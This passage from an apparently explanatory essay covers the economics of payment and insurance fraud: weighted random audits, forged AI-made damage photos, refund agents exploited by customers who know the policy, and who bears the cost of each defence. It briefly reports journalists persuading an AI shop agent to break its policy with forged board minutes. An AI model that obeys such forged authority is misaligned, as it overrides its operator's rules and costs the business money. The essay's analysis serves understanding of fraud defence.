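Each payment let through from the first group represents 10 payments, and each from the second represents 100. With these weights, the processor can estimate that 3,900 of the 10,000 payments are fraudulent and that the filter would turn away 6,100 honest customers. Without them, it would put the fraud rate at 27% instead of 39%.

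At $80 a payment, the 219 frauds cost $17,520. Letting through the same number of payments regardless of their scores would have cost about $25,600, because more of them would have been highly suspicious. The cheaper method makes the estimate for the second group less certain, because that estimate rests on only 20 payments.

As with other random rules, repeated attempts can defeat this one, so the processor should make one choice per card and keep to it.

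Dionne and colleagues' data include a random sample of about 1,000 claims that the insurer had already accepted and its staff had not suspected. Of these, 55 showed some sign of fraud. Of the 857 claims that staff had referred for investigation, 184 showed no sign of fraud. Data on the referrals alone would have revealed these false alarms but not the frauds that staff had missed. An operator whose AI system approves refunds could draw the same kind of random sample from the approved refunds.

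### When evidence is cheap to forge

Anyone can now use an image generator to add a crack to a photo of an intact plate or to produce a garage bill for a repair that never happened. Dionne and colleagues' model, which predates these tools, gives the condition under which a warning sign remains informative despite such forgery. If the sign appears in a share *a* of fraudulent claims and a share *h* of honest ones, and a share *s* of fraudsters learn to hide it, then *a*(1 − *s*) must be greater than *h*.

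For example, a shop receives 1,000 refund claims of $50 each, of which 100 are false, and asks every claimant for a photo of the damage. Half of the fraudsters and 5% of honest customers can't provide a convincing one. The request stops 50 false claims, worth $2,500, and turns away 45 honest customers. If image generators let 45 of those 50 fraudsters produce a convincing photo, the request stops only five false claims but still turns away 45 honest customers. The photo then provides no information about whether a claim is false, because 5% of fraudsters and 5% of honest customers fail.

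The shop could instead ask for evidence that the claimant doesn't produce, such as a courier's record, or for the damaged item itself. The Kenyan results suggest the same approach, since incoming calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. An insurer can send its own assessor or get the bill directly from the garage, though a dishonest garage could still help a claimant.

Figures on detected fraud are a poor measure of how common AI-made evidence is. *Insurance Claims Fraud* (Muller, Schmeiser and Wagner, 2021) cites a 2012 report by the Association of British Insurers that its members had uncovered 139,000 dishonest claims. A total like that can rise because fraud has increased or because insurers have become better at finding it. The problem is worse with AI-made images because the most convincing forgeries are never counted. Vendors of detection software also have a reason to make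 the threat look large. Investigating a random sample of paid claims would give a better estimate, if the investigators check more than the images.

### Refund agents and customers who know the policy

An AI agent that handles refunds can lose money while following its policy perfectly. Suppose a shop refunds damaged items priced under $30 without asking for them back. It sells 10,000 items at $25 each, and 2% arrive damaged, so honest refunds cost $5,000. If 50 customers who know the policy each make ten false claims, the shop pays another $12,500, and the agent would still pass a test of whether it follows the policy.

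Limiting each customer to one such refund would cut false claims to $1,250, if the shop can stop people from opening new accounts. An honest customer who receives a second damaged item would have to send it back, which is a much smaller burden than being refused a refund.

Customers can also persuade an agent to break its policy, as the journalists did when they gave Anthropic's shop forged board minutes. A company may have to honour what its agent tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline refused his claim, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to compensate him for the chatbot's mistake.

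### What honest customers pay

Most defences against fraud impose some cost on honest customers, but they spread it differently.

| Response | Effect on fraudsters | Who bears the cost among honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price for everyone | Little | All of them, a small amount each |
| Higher price after a claim | Deters those who plan to stay | Those with genuine losses |
| Deposit, forfeited for fraud | Makes a failed attempt costly | People short of cash, and anyone wrongly accused |
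| Delay | Gives disputes and duplicate claims time to appear | People who need the money quickly |
| Extra proof | Stops those who can't forge it | People without receipts or records |
| Refusal | Stops the payment | Those who resemble fraudsters |
| Shifting liability | Depends on whether the new bearer can prevent fraud | Victims of fraud, if the loss falls on customers |

The closest equivalent of a dealer's margin in insurance is a higher premium for everyone. In Dionne and colleagues' data, fraud would cost about €22.60 per policyholder a year if the insurer investigated no claims. With the best threshold for investigating claims, the remaining fraud and the investigations together cost €13.21. Few honest drivers would give up their insurance over either amount, so this market is in little danger of the collapse Akerlof described.

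Muller and colleagues describe insurers that raise a customer's next premium after any claim instead of investigating it, a common practice in car insurance. To deter someone with no scruples from making a false claim of €1,284, the increase would have to cost him at least that much over time. Honest claimants would then repay everything they received, making the policy little more than a loan. A smaller increase deters fewer fraudsters, and a fraudster can avoid it by changing insurer if companies don't share records.

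A deposit places less of the cost on honest claimants. With the best threshold, a fraudster has a 33% chance of collecting €1,284 and otherwise gets nothing, so he gains €424 on average. A deposit of about €632 would remove that gain. Honest claimants would get it back, but many could not spare €632 just after their car had been stolen. A fine for proven fraud would have the same effect without that burden, if the insurer can find the fraudster and make him pay.

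The best policy also investigates some honest policyholders more often than others. Dionne and colleagues found that fraud was more common among policyholders whose car's value did not match their income and among those with no cover for damage to the car. The best policy investigates about 2.6% of honest claims from policyholders with neither characteristic, and about 5.4% from one group with only one of them. An honest driver in that group is therefore about twice as likely to be investigated, because other drivers who share the characteristic commit more fraud.

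Shifting liability can reduce fraud if the loss falls on whoever can best prevent it. A shop that must cover disputed payments has a reason to check its orders, whereas a cardholder whose number leaked from someone else's database could have done little to stop the fraud.

### Why fraud is closer to dealing than jailbreaks are

An online shop can work out how much fraud it can afford, much as a dealer does. Suppose it buys an item for $70 and sells it for $100. It earns $30 on an honest order and loses $70 on a fraudulent one, since it has to refund the cardholder and rarely gets the item back. It breaks even when 30% of orders are fraudulent. In general, ignoring dispute fees, a shop breaks even when the fraudulent share of its orders equals its profit margin as a share of the price. A grocer with a 5% margin therefore has to refuse some orders that a software company with a higher margin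 could accept.

Unlike most operators of safeguards against jailbreaks, the shop can cover its losses with money from honest customers. It can also learn by experiment, because a mistake costs $70 and it can eventually tell from its accounts whether a policy is profitable. The insurer has an advantage over a dealer without last look, because it can investigate a claim before paying, while the dealer must trade before it can investigate.

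The comparison with shops is weaker for public benefits. In Colombia, money that went to families above the eligibility threshold was not available for poorer ones, and a family wrongly refused health insurance may lose far more than the premium. An agency that uses an AI system to decide such claims should give more weight to the harm of a wrongful refusal than to the money the refusal saves, and should accept more fraud than a shop would.
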